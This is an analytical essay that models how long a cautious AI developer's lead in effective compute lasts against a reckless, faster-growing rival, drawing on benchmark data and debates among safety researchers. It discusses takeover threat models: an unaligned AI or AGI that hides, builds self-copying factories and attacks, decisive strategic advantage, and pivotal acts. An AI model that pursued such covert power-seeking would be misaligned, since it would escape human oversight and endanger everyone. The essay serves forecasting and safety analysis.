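# How long a cautious AI leader stays ahead of a faster-growing, reckless rival

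## What is being compared: the leader, the rival and the size of a lead

A lead in artificial intelligence is the margin by which one developer, country or AI system is ahead of another in computing power and in what its models can do. Leads matter to AI safety because a developer that tests a model for longer, or holds it back until its safeguards are ready, improves more slowly than one that does neither. A careful developer that starts well ahead may stay ahead long enough for its caution to do some good, depending on how large its lead is, how fast each side grows, and whether that growth speeds up or slows down.

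The leader is the careful actor, which is ahead in computing power and capability but accepts slower progress for the sake of safety. The rival is behind and takes more risk to improve faster. It may be a company, a state or an unaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### The dispute

Some people expect the leader to be able to hold off the rival more or less indefinitely. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by Boaz Barak of Harvard, states this view clearly. Barak argues that the damage a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, not on its absolute power. North Korea's present arsenal, for example, might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. As a first approximation, Barak measures intelligence in units of compute (the amount of calculation that chips perform). Attackers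 use some of the world's compute, defenders use some, and the rest goes to ordinary profit-seeking work. Defenders currently use more than attackers. AI makes each unit more useful to both, so Barak argues that the present order should survive as long as the defenders' share stays dominant. He adds that aligned systems, being ahead, would discover any dangerous technology first, which would leave time to prepare for it.

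Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, had already argued the opposite in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.) He expects good AGIs to fail against bad ones in many scenarios, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act freely, and responsible owners will be reluctant to use them aggressively.

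The worry about growth comes from Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). Herd supposes that the technical problem of alignment is solved and that AGIs reliably follow orders. In his scenario, AGIs spread to more owners until one owner orders an AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, and keep improving until it has an attack that works. Herd thinks whoever does this first probably wins, because a hidden project can improve "at a fast exponential rate".

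A reader objected that defenders can also grow exponentially, in which case everything gets bigger and the balance stays the same. Herd answered that the worst actors would go "all-out exponential" first, since better people would hesitate to turn the moon, let alone the earth, over to military and industrial production. He also granted that the real dynamics are more complicated and the outcome is unknown.

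Who is right depends on whether restraint slows the leader's growth. If both sides' resources grow at the same steady rate, a leader with ten times as much keeps that ratio forever, and the reader is right. If restraint slows the leader, the ratio shrinks every year and, if both growth rates hold steady, eventually reaches 1 from any starting point. Herd is then right about the direction, but neither of them estimated how long the rival would take to catch up. It could take eighteen months or forty years, which call for very different plans.

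### Effective compute and the speed of growth

Chips alone are a poor measure of a lead because better software gets more out of the same chips. If one developer's training method needs only a quarter as much computation as a rival's to reach the same result, each of that developer's chips does the work of four of the rival's. Effective compute accounts for this difference by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

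An extreme case shows how much software can matter. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts a new kind of AI, closer in design to the human brain, that would reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. He guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough. If the rival found a similar thousandfold gain in efficiency while the leader had ten times as many chips but the old software, the rival would have 100 times the leader's effective compute. Byrnes's forecast is a minority one (he reckons that more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety and governance expect today's language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence), and its main support is that the brain runs on so little compute, but it is a good reason not to measure a lead in chips.

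Three numbers describe how fast effective compute grows, and it is easy to confuse them:

- The growth factor is the number by which it multiplies in a year.
- The growth rate is the natural logarithm of the growth factor.
- The doubling time is ln 2, about 0.693, divided by the growth rate.

A developer whose effective compute grows 4-fold a year has a growth rate of ln 4 = 1.386 per year and a doubling time of 0.693 / 1.386 = 0.5 years. This is consistent with two doublings a year making a factor of four.

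In this example, a leader starts with 10 times the rival's effective compute. The leader's compute grows 4-fold a year, while the rival's grows 8-fold, doubling every four months. These figures are invented for easy calculation, so the results that follow from them are illustrations. The rival's growth factor is twice the leader's, but its growth rate is only 1.5 times the leader's, because its compute doubles three times a year and the leader's doubles twice. The ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's halves each year, from 10 to 5 after one year and 2.5 after two.

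### A ratio is not a length of time

People describe a lead either as a ratio, such as "ten times the compute", or as a time, such as "a year ahead". These are different quantities, though people often treat them as the same. The ratio lead, K, is the leader's effective compute divided by the rival's at one moment. The time lag, T, is how long after the leader the rival reaches a given level.

To turn today's ratio into a lag, ask how long the rival needs to get to where the leader is now. It has to grow 10-fold, and it grows 8-fold a year, so

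T = ln K / (rival's growth rate) = ln 10 / ln 8 = 2.303 / 2.079 = 1.1 years.

For a given ratio, the lag depends only on the rival's speed, because it is the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level, which is fixed. The same ratio therefore means a shorter lag when the rival grows faster. If both sides grew 64-fold a year, a ratio of 10 would stay at 10 permanently, and the lag would be about half a year.

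Barak's argument depends on both the ratio and the lag. The ratio determines whether defenders outspend attackers, and the lag determines whether aligned systems find dangerous technology first, with enough time to prepare. A large ratio does not guarantee a long enough lag.

The lag also depends on the level of effective compute at which one measures it. Here is the example for five levels, each given as a multiple of the rival's effective compute today, assuming the leader also grew 4-fold a year in the past.

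| Level | Leader reaches it | Rival reaches it | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 years ago | today | 1.66 years |
| 10 | today | in 1.11 years | 1.11 years |
| 100 | in 1.66 years | in 2.21 years | 0.55 years |
| 1,000 | in 3.32 years | in 3.32 years | none |
| 10,000 | in 4.98 years | in 4.43 years | rival first by 0.55 years |

The rival has just reached the level the leader was at twenty months ago. Because the rival is growing faster, it will match the leader's present models in about thirteen months, so an observer who expects twenty months of warning would be wrong.

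### What it means for a lead to end

The question "how long does the lead last?" has at least three meanings, with different answers even when everyone agrees on the growth rates.

In the simplest sense, the lead ends when the rival catches up. The catch-up time, t*, is the time until the ratio lead falls to 1. It depends only on the starting ratio and the difference between the growth rates, and in the example it is 3.3 years. But the leader may need more than parity. In the discussion under *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak explained that he meant unaligned systems that are "completely dominated", as North Korea's nuclear forces are by those of the United States. A near balance like that between the United States and Russia would not be enough. This implies a minimum ratio above 1, the required superiority D, that the leader needs to do what the lead was for, such as defend everyone else.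 If D is 5, the leader in the example has one year instead of 3.3. Barak gives no figure for D, and says the safe ratio could shift as AI improves, since AI may not help attackers and defenders equally.

Someone who expects one particular capability to settle the contest will care more about who reaches it first than about parity. Byrnes describes a decisive strategic advantage, a position in which an AI could kill everyone and run the world by itself. Herd discusses a "pivotal act", a move by which the first owner of a powerful AGI stops anyone else from building one. In the table, who gets there first depends on whether the decisive level is below or above 1,000 units, where the two are equal. If it is 100 units, the leader gets there more than six months before the rival, and it doesn't matter that the rival would have overtaken the leader later. If it is 10,000 units, the rival gets there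 first by the same margin.

A lead is useful only to someone willing to act on it. One reader told Herd that his scenario seemed to contradict itself, because if the first attack wins, a pivotal act by the responsible leader must also be feasible. Herd replied that such an act might be feasible but bloody, so decent people put it off and the worst actor moves instead. A growth model can show only who has the opportunity to act.

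The rival may also become dangerous without ever catching up. Suppose the leader's present level is enough to design a weapon that kills millions of people. The rival reaches that level in 1.1 years. The leader is still 4.6 times ahead by then, but that lead helps only if it lets the leader stop the weapon. The danger begins when the rival reaches a fixed level, and that date depends on how quickly the cost of reaching the level falls for later developers.

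Barak denies that there is any level at which disaster follows automatically. He thinks the outcome always depends on the balance of forces at the time. A critic in the same discussion replied that dangerous technologies come one after another, that each is a separate chance to fail, and that defenders need enough lead time against every one. Barak took this to mean that defence would have to be infinitely harder than attack. The critic answered that it would not, and gave the example of an asteroid headed for the earth in 1825. Stopping it would have taken a finite effort, but far more than people could have managed in the few years available.

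The critic seems right that a finite D is not enough for safety if the leader's actual ratio is below D for even one weapon, or if the defence takes longer to build than the lag allows. Whether any real technology is like that is an empirical question that neither side settled. The ratio is the right thing to track if defence works whenever the defender is much stronger, but if some weapons have no affordable defence once they exist, the rival's own progress towards the fixed level matters instead.

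### One law for growth

So far both sides have grown at constant rates. That may be wrong in either direction. AI systems may help to build their successors, so that progress feeds on itself, or the easy improvements may run out. A single formula covers all of these cases:

growth rate = coefficient × (level to the power ε)

In symbols, with C for effective compute and a for the coefficient,

(1/C) · dC/dt = a · C^ε

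The left-hand side is the growth rate, the speed at which C increases as a fraction of its present size. The growth coefficient a determines how fast an actor grows at a given level of C. A reckless actor has a higher a because it skips tests and runs riskier experiments. The rival's coefficient divided by the leader's is m, which is 1.5 in the example. Changing the unit of C multiplies both coefficients by the same factor, so m does not change.

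The acceleration exponent ε (epsilon) says how strongly the growth rate depends on the level already reached. It gives three regimes:

- With ε = 0 the level drops out, because any number to the power zero is 1. The growth rate is constant, every doubling takes as long as the last, and growth is exponential.
- With ε above 0 growth accelerates. At ε = 0.1 each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before.
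- With ε below 0 returns diminish. At ε = −0.1 each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer.

The seven per cent effect compounds, and it differs between the two sides. When ε is positive, being ahead makes a side grow faster. At ε = 0.1, a tenfold lead makes the leader's growth rate 26 per cent higher than it would be at the rival's level, which offsets part of the rival's advantage in m. When ε is negative, the side that is behind benefits instead.

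The law is a drastic simplification. It uses one number for capability, which Barak, who does much the same, calls an oversimplification. Real systems are uneven, so a rival that is behind overall could be ahead in biology or in breaking into computers, and one such strength might be enough. The law also describes smooth growth, so a sudden change of the kind Byrnes expects would have to be added as a jump in the rival's level, on a date that can't be predicted from growth rates.

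The calculation also leaves out conflict. Herd's rival hides and then attacks, while a bold enough leader might sabotage competing projects before they mature. Either could end the race long before the two curves cross. In the example, the rival takes 3.3 years to catch up if no one interferes. If the leader can find the rival and shut it down in the second year, its lead only has to last until then. A rival that can win by surprise at half the leader's strength needs only 2.3 years.

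## Catch-up time when both grow exponentially

When the acceleration exponent is zero, each side grows at a fixed rate for as long as the contest lasts, and the catch-up time follows in a few lines. Let a be the leader's growth rate and b the rival's, and count effective compute in units of what the rival has today. After t years the leader has K · e^(at) and the rival has e^(bt), so the ratio lead is

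K · e^(−(b − a)t)

The lead ends when this equals 1. Taking logarithms gives

t* = ln K / (b − a)

In the running example, a is ln 4 and b is ln 8. The difference is ln 2, so t* = 2.303 / 0.693 = 3.3 years. If b is no larger than a, the rival never catches up.

The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so t* depends on the ratio of the two sides' annual growth factors, not on how large those factors are. A rival that grows 64-fold a year against a leader's 32-fold also needs 3.3 years to catch up, as does a rival that doubles each year while the leader stands still.

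It may seem odd that the rival needs 3.3 years when it will reach the leader's present level in 1.1. By then the leader has grown another 4.6-fold. The rival needs 0.74 years to cover that stretch, and the leader moves on again in the meantime. Each stage of the chase takes two-thirds as long as the one before, because the leader's growth rate is two-thirds of the rival's, and the stages add up to 3.3 years. In general

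t* = T · m / (m − 1)

where T is the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level and m is the rival's growth coefficient divided by the leader's. With m at 1.5, catching up takes three times T. With m at 1.1 it takes eleven times T. Someone who knows only that the rival is a year behind can't tell whether the lead will last three years or eleven.

### Head starts and growth differences

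Catch-up time grows with the logarithm of the leader's initial advantage. In the example, doubling that advantage from 10 to 20 adds one year. Raising it from 10 to 100 adds 3.3 years, for a total of 6.6, but requires ten times as much effective compute.

The growth difference has a much stronger effect, because halving it doubles the catch-up time. The leader could get the same 6.6 years by growing 5.7-fold a year instead of 4-fold, or by somehow holding the rival to 5.7-fold instead of 8-fold. The table gives catch-up times for a leader that grows 4-fold a year.

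| Rival's growth per year | Leader starts 3 times ahead | 10 times ahead | 100 times ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4-fold | 11.5 years | 24 years | 48 years |
| 5-fold | 4.9 years | 10.3 years | 20.6 years |
| 5.7-fold | 3.2 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 8-fold | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

In the top row, the rival's annual growth factor is only 10 per cent larger than the leader's, and a tenfold lead lasts 24 years. Small errors in the growth rates change that figure a lot. If the leader really grows 4.2-fold a year, the lead lasts about 50 years, and if it grows 4.5-fold, the rival keeps falling further behind. Nobody measures growth that precisely, so when the two rates are close, one can conclude only that catch-up is a long way off, if it happens at all.

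Herd fears an actor who goes "all-out exponential". By this arithmetic, a rival slightly less scrupulous than the leader poses little threat, even over decades. For Herd's scenario to happen, recklessness must make growth much faster, closer to doubling the annual growth factor than to raising it by a tenth.

### When parity is too late

With a required superiority of D, the usable lead ends at

ln(K / D) / (b − a)

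If D is 3, the usable lead in the example is ln 3.33 / ln 2 = 1.7 years, about half of the 3.3 years the rival needs to catch up. This requirement shortens the lead by 1.6 years, however large the lead was at the start. A leader that starts less than three times ahead has no usable lead, even though it is ahead of its rival.

D can also be below 1. If defence is so much easier than attack that the leader can hold out against a rival with twice its effective compute, the safe period lasts 4.3 years, including a final year in which the rival has the lead.

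The required superiority could itself change, as Barak allows. Suppose D starts at 3 and doubles every year because AI helps attackers more than defenders. The requirement then rises to meet the falling lead, and the usable period shrinks to ten months:

ln(K / D) / (b − a + d) = 1.204 / (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.87 years

Here d is the growth rate of D. If both sides grow equally fast, b − a is zero and the ratio stays at 10, but the usable lead still ends after 1.7 years. A constant ratio protects the leader only while the relative cost of attack and defence stays the same, so the reader who told Herd that matched growth preserves the balance was also assuming that technology would not change that relative cost.

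### Reaching a decisive level first

If one capability settles the contest, the growth rates also determine who reaches it first. Suppose the decisive level is X times what the leader has today. The leader needs ln X / a years. The rival has further to go and needs ln(KX) / b. Setting the two equal and solving for X gives the level at which they tie:

X = K^(1 / (m − 1))

In the example m is 1.5, so the exponent is 2 and X is 100. The leader is first to reach any level below 100 times its present one, and the rival overtakes it at that point. With a hundredfold head start, X would be 10,000.

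Absolute speed doesn't affect the date of parity, but it greatly affects what the leader reaches first. If the leader grows 32-fold a year and the rival 64-fold, they still draw level after 3.3 years, but by then the leader has multiplied its effective compute 100,000 times and reached every capability along the way first. If the leader stands still while the rival doubles each year, the lead also lasts 3.3 years, but the leader gains no new capabilities in that time. If there is a decisive capability, the leader is therefore better off in the fast race, even though its lead lasts equally long in both.

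Reaching a capability level first is of little use if the rival reaches it a week later. The leader's margin shrinks as the level rises, and at 30 times the leader's present effective compute it is only about three and a half months. A leader that needs six months to prepare a defence will have that long only for capabilities within about 12 times its present effective compute. Uncertainty about where a decisive level lies, if one exists, therefore hampers planning as much as uncertainty about the growth rates.

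### Measured rates of progress

Capability benchmarks don't measure effective compute directly, but they do track what it buys.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. If every point took the same percentage increase in effective compute, a linear rise in the index would mean exponential growth in effective compute. With the leader's effective compute growing 4-fold a year, one point would then correspond to an increase of about 10 per cent. This conversion is an assumption, and others would fit the same scores.

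METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses task length instead. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put the newer pace at 10-fold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly.

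These rates are less certain than they look. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. GPT-4 managed four minutes in March 2023. Growth from four minutes to 12 hours over that period means a doubling every 4.7 months, but the ends of the interval give 5.6 and 3.5 months, a range that covers much of the disagreement about whether progress has sped up.

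These doubling times are similar to the example's four and six months, but they measure task length, while the example's measure effective compute. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and the model has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the work at each one. It will get through 69 steps half the time. If the chance of error falls to half a per cent, it will get through 138. The time horizon has doubled because the model makes half as many mistakes, and that improvement could take much more or much less than double the compute, depending on the task and on how the developer trained the model. If effective compute doubles every six months while task length grows tenfold a year, each doubling of compute multiplies task length by 3.2. On the older trend, the same doubling would have multiplied it by 1.8.

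A model that can do tasks four times as long as another model can therefore doesn't have four times the effective compute. Time lags are safer to compare than ratios, because a rival that reaches a given score eight months after the leader is eight months behind on any scale that rises with effective compute.

The growth of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is also an incomplete guide. A developer that doubles both its physical compute and its software efficiency each year increases its effective compute 4-fold a year. Anthropic's recent progress suggests that software can contribute a lot. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).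 According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. A rival could plausibly gain a growth premium in the same way, without buying chips any faster than the leader.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

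The worry about easily checked tasks applies to the other measurements too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and those three relied heavily on programming and mathematics. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Naam makes a stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using OpenAI's figures on its internal work, he argues that the length of real research tasks the company's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

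If Naam is right, leads last longer than benchmark growth suggests. Halving both growth rates leaves m at 1.5 but halves the difference between them, so the catch-up time in the example doubles from 3.3 years to 6.6. The boundary stays at 100 times the leader's present level, but both sides take twice as long to reach it.

### Whether a growth premium lasts

All of these catch-up times assume that the rival keeps its extra growth until it draws level. In the example, the rival has to keep it through about ten doublings of its own effective compute. If the extra growth lasts only one year, the lead drops from 10 to 5 and stays there.

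A premium could also fade gradually. If the gap between the growth rates halves every year, the ratio settles at 3.7 and the rival never catches up. The rival eventually reaches parity only if its premium takes at least 2.3 years to halve. But a half-life of 1.2 years is enough to bring the ratio down to 3, so a leader that needs to dominate is much less protected by the fading of the premium than one that only needs to stay in front.

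There is a general economic reason to expect the rival's growth advantage to fade. A company or country can grow far more easily if it trades than if it has to make everything itself. But if the parties to a trade share the gains evenly, everyone else gains as much in absolute terms as the fast grower does, so an actor can outgrow the rest of the world by a wide margin only while it is small. The East Asian economies that grew quickly in the second half of the twentieth century slowed down as their incomes approached those of other developed countries. Tesla could raise its revenue by about half each year for a decade because it began with almost none of the car market. On this view, a rival has to trade to grow quickly, and its growth slows to the common pace once it is large.

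The argument is strongest against Herd's scenario, because a project in hiding can't trade openly. It helps much less if the leader needs superiority. If we take the assumption of even gains literally, and all growth comes from trade between the two sides, the leader's 10 units and the rival's 1 increase by the same amount. The leader's ratio to the rival never quite reaches 1, but it falls to 3 once each side has gained 3.5 units. A leader growing 4-fold a year gains that much in under three months. Trade on those terms would keep the rival from overtaking, but it would end the usable lead far sooner than the example's rates do.

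The best reply is that trade evens out growth only if new technology spreads through the economy about as fast as the front-runner produces it. If the front-runner's AI systems improve every few weeks, its competitors may have only just adopted one advance when the next makes it obsolete. Some people who expect AI to sharply accelerate its own development think that even a small country with a six-month head start could outgrow the rest of the world during that acceleration, barring war or an embargo. They concede that countries that fell behind might catch up, or nearly catch up, if the burst of software progress ends and many years of industrial growth follow.

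This reply is convincing for a premium that lasts months, but weaker for one that has to last 3.3 years, because the rival must keep its discoveries from spreading, or keep replacing them, for that whole time.

The record of real competitors is short, but it gives little support to a constant premium. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than OpenAI's and caught up with it in 2026, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks Anthropic's growth might now slow to the field's overall rate. But revenue is a poor proxy for effective compute. Epoch's index allows a more direct comparison, because we can look up when any developer first released a model that scored at least as high as one from a developer that is behind. The table does this for four leading Chinese models.

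| Chinese model | Released | First model to score as high | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

If both growth rates were constant, this kind of lag would shrink by m − 1 years every year, or six months a year in the example. The actual lag has changed much less steadily. It grew from one month to seven during 2025, and a forecast based only on that year would have been that the Chinese developers would never catch up. A forecast based only on the period from November 2025 to July 2026 would put m at about 1.3 and parity in late 2027.

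Part of this is noise. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 is five points wide, or about four months of progress at the frontier. Release dates also leave out models that developers have trained but not released. METR saw three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026, so the leading laboratory may be further ahead of its rivals than public releases suggest.

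Even so, the lag of four or five months between GPT-5.4 Pro and Kimi K3 is much shorter than the twenty-month lag of the example's rival. A leader growing 4-fold a year grows only about 1.7-fold in four or five months. Against a rival with the example's premium, a lead of that size would last about nine months.

The leader's own growth rate can also change, as Anthropic's did, and growth that rises with capability needs a different calculation. But even one change in growth rate can overturn the result here. If the example's leader sped up by Anthropic's factor of 1.9, it would grow 14-fold a year, faster than the rival, and its lead would widen. If only the rival sped up by 1.9, the tenfold lead would be gone in eleven months. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a smaller speed-up for the year,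 between 1.15 and 1.3. With a speed-up of 1.3, the example's leader would still lose its lead after about eight years.

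## When growth accelerates as capability rises

If capability caused Anthropic's speed-up, the developer with the best models would also have the best tools for building their successors, so being ahead would make it grow faster. In the growth law, this corresponds to an acceleration exponent ε above zero. A cautious leader could then slow down somewhat without its lead shrinking.

### Solving the growth law

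The growth law sets the growth rate of effective compute, C, equal to a · C^ε. Multiplying both sides by C gives the absolute rate of change:

dC/dt = a · C^(1 + ε)

The solution is

C(t) = C₀ · (1 − ε · g · t)^(−1/ε)

where C₀ is today's level and g is today's growth rate, a · C₀^ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, this turns into ordinary exponential growth.

A leader that grows 4-fold a year today has g = 1.386. At ε = 0.1, it multiplies its effective compute by 26 over the next two years, instead of the 16 it would reach at a constant growth rate, and by another 126 over the two years after that. The expression in brackets reaches zero after 1/(εg) = 7.2 years, when the formula gives infinite effective compute. A real leader would run short of chips, energy or ideas before then, so the formula can apply only until some limit slows its growth.

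### A constant lag and a widening ratio

Suppose first that the rival takes no extra risks, so that both sides have the same coefficient. The rival then follows the leader's path exactly, some fixed time later. With g as the leader's present growth rate, that time is

T = (K^ε − 1) / (ε · g)

For a tenfold lead and ε = 0.1, it comes to 1.87 years, or 22 months. The lag never changes, but the ratio does.

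| Years from now | Time lag | Leader's effective compute divided by the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 months | 10 |
| 2 | 22 months | 21 |
| 4 | 22 months | 98 |
| 6 | 22 months | 11,000 |

Two equally fast actors stay the same time apart whether growth is exponential or accelerating. Under exponential growth, the ratio of their capabilities also stays constant. When growth accelerates, the leader fits more and more doublings into the same 22 months, so the ratio grows without limit for as long as the growth law holds.

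Accelerating growth is good news for Barak, who cares about the balance of forces, because defenders who start ahead end up dominating. It is less good for anyone who needs time to prepare. The leader still discovers a dangerous capability 22 months before the rival reaches it, but each 22-month period brings far more new capabilities than the one before. If each capability needs its own tests and defences, 22 months may eventually be too short.

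### How reckless the rival has to be

Now let the rival's coefficient be m times the leader's. If the law held forever, each side would reach infinite effective compute after 1/ε divided by its present growth rate. The rival overtakes only if its date comes first, and therefore only if it is growing faster than the leader today. Its smaller size divides its growth rate by K^ε relative to the leader's, while its recklessness multiplies it by m. It catches up only if

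m > K^ε

With K = 10 and m = 1.5, the dividing value of ε is ln 1.5 / ln 10 = 0.18. Below it, the catch-up time is

t* = (K^ε − 1) / (ε · (m − 1) · g)

The table applies this to the example, with the leader growing 4-fold a year today.

| ε | Rival's growth per year today | Ratio after two years | Catch-up time | Leader's growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8-fold | 2.5 | 3.3 years | 100-fold |
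| 0.05 | 6.4-fold | 3.3 | 3.5 years | 270-fold |
| 0.1 | 5.2-fold | 4.7 | 3.7 years | 1,500-fold |
| 0.15 | 4.4-fold | 7.4 | 4.0 years | 110,000-fold |
| 0.2 | 3.7-fold | 14 | never | – |
| 0.3 | 2.8-fold | 144 | never | – |

The catch-up time barely changes as ε rises towards 0.18, beyond which the rival never catches up. Below that point, a higher ε lets the leader get more done before it is caught. At ε = 0.15 the leader still loses its lead after four years, but by then it has gone through seventeen doublings and reached every capability along the way first. Someone who expects a single capability to settle the contest therefore has much less reason to worry about this rival at ε = 0.15 than at zero.

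Acceleration also helps leaders that need superiority more than it helps those that need only parity. If the required superiority D is 5, the usable lead lasts 1.9 years at ε = 0.1, compared with one year under exponential growth. The rival's growth rate is only slightly higher than the leader's at the start, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's falls slowly while it is still high.

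All this assumes that we know the rival's coefficient. In practice an observer is more likely to know how fast each side is growing now. For given current growth rates, acceleration has the opposite effect and lets the rival catch up sooner. If the leader is growing 4-fold a year and a rival one-tenth its size is growing 8-fold, the rival catches up in 2.1 years when ε is 0.1 and in 1.2 years when ε is 0.3. Because smaller size slows growth, the rival must have a much higher coefficient to be growing faster than the leader (three times the leader's, at ε = 0.3), and its size disadvantage disappears as it closes the gap.

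Acceleration magnifies whichever growth advantage exists today. If the leader is growing faster, its lead widens. If the rival is growing faster, it catches up sooner than the exponential formula predicts. A leader deciding whether it can be more cautious should compare the two current growth rates before considering the size of its lead.

Accelerating growth does little to protect a small lead. The lag of four or five months between American and Chinese models implies that the leader is roughly 1.7 times ahead, if it grows 4-fold a year. With that lead, it needs ε above 0.76 to hold off a rival whose growth coefficient is 1.5 times its own (m = 1.5). At ε = 0.3, a rival overtakes it with a coefficient only 17 per cent higher.

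### Where the acceleration would come from

The usual candidate for growth that accelerates as capability rises is AI that does AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether progress would speed up once AI systems can do all of that research themselves, even without more chips.

A toy model starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the three doublings take two months, three, and four and a half, and progress slows. If the second takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, they take two months, one and a half, and just over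 one, and progress accelerates. The doublings come at a steady pace if each takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

A general version has two exponents. The amount of AI research a developer can do is proportional to its research compute multiplied by its software level, because better software lets the same chips do more thinking. Raise that amount to the power λ (lambda), which is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Then divide by the software level to the power β (beta), which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The result is

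software growth rate ∝ (research compute)^λ × (software level)^(λ − β)

With the chips fixed, effective compute grows only through software, so the acceleration exponent ε is λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when λ/β is above 1.

Eth and Davidson call this ratio r. It is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research ever done on it doubles, so one can estimate it from human research before any automation. Epoch AI found that r for computer vision was probably about 1.4, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 to 3.5. The formula ε = λ · (1 − 1/r) converts these estimates into values of ε, but the results depend on λ.

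| Kind of software | Estimated r | ε if λ = 1 | ε if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

The example's dividing value is 0.18. On the computer-vision estimate, a rival with m = 1.5 never catches up if λ is 1 and barely catches up if λ is 0.6. The interval around that estimate is far wider than the difference between these two cases, and ranges from slowing growth to acceleration strong enough to make the lead permanent.

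Eth and Davidson think r for AI software is higher than these figures suggest. Better training methods combine with other improvements, such as better prompting or running models faster, and efficiency figures leave out new capabilities. They think each of these two factors might double r, and settle on a range of about 1 to 4.

Eth and Davidson then cut their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made past progress while their supply of computing power was growing. More chips let them run more experiments and look for good algorithms at scales nobody had tried before. With a fixed stock of chips, the easy discoveries might run out faster. Eth and Davidson answer that better software also makes experiments less computationally demanding, and that small experiments often predict the results of large ones. Training a new model also takes months, but they argue that more efficient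 training can shorten each run, so the wait would probably delay an explosion without preventing one. Both replies are reasonable, but neither is supported by data from a period when computing power was fixed.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, agree that past estimates put substantial probability on r above 1. But they think the data are weak and the models misspecified, and they would rather run targeted experiments than keep reanalysing the same historical data. Experiments also seem the better way to compare leads, because a change of a few hundredths in ε is enough to turn a four-year lead into one that never ends, and no existing estimate is nearly that precise.

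Recklessness doesn't necessarily affect ε. A developer that skips tests gets more research done with the same software, which raises its coefficient but doesn't make ideas easier to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same separation in its simplest model, where higher research productivity speeds up progress without changing whether progress feeds on itself. This is a reason to give both sides the same exponent and let them differ only in m. But they could differ in both if the rival handed its research over to AI while the leader insisted on human approval at every step.

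### Chips as a continuing advantage

Unlike the simple growth law, the software law distinguishes software from research compute. Ideas get harder to find as software improves, but buying more chips does not itself make them harder to find. Growth therefore scales with a lead in research compute to the power λ, but with a lead in software only to the power λ − β.

Suppose the leader's tenfold lead consists of 5 times the rival's research compute and twice its software level, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. These values are illustrative. If the two sides were equally reckless, the leader's software would grow faster than the rival's by a factor of

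5^0.6 × 2^0.1 = 2.63 × 1.07 = 2.8

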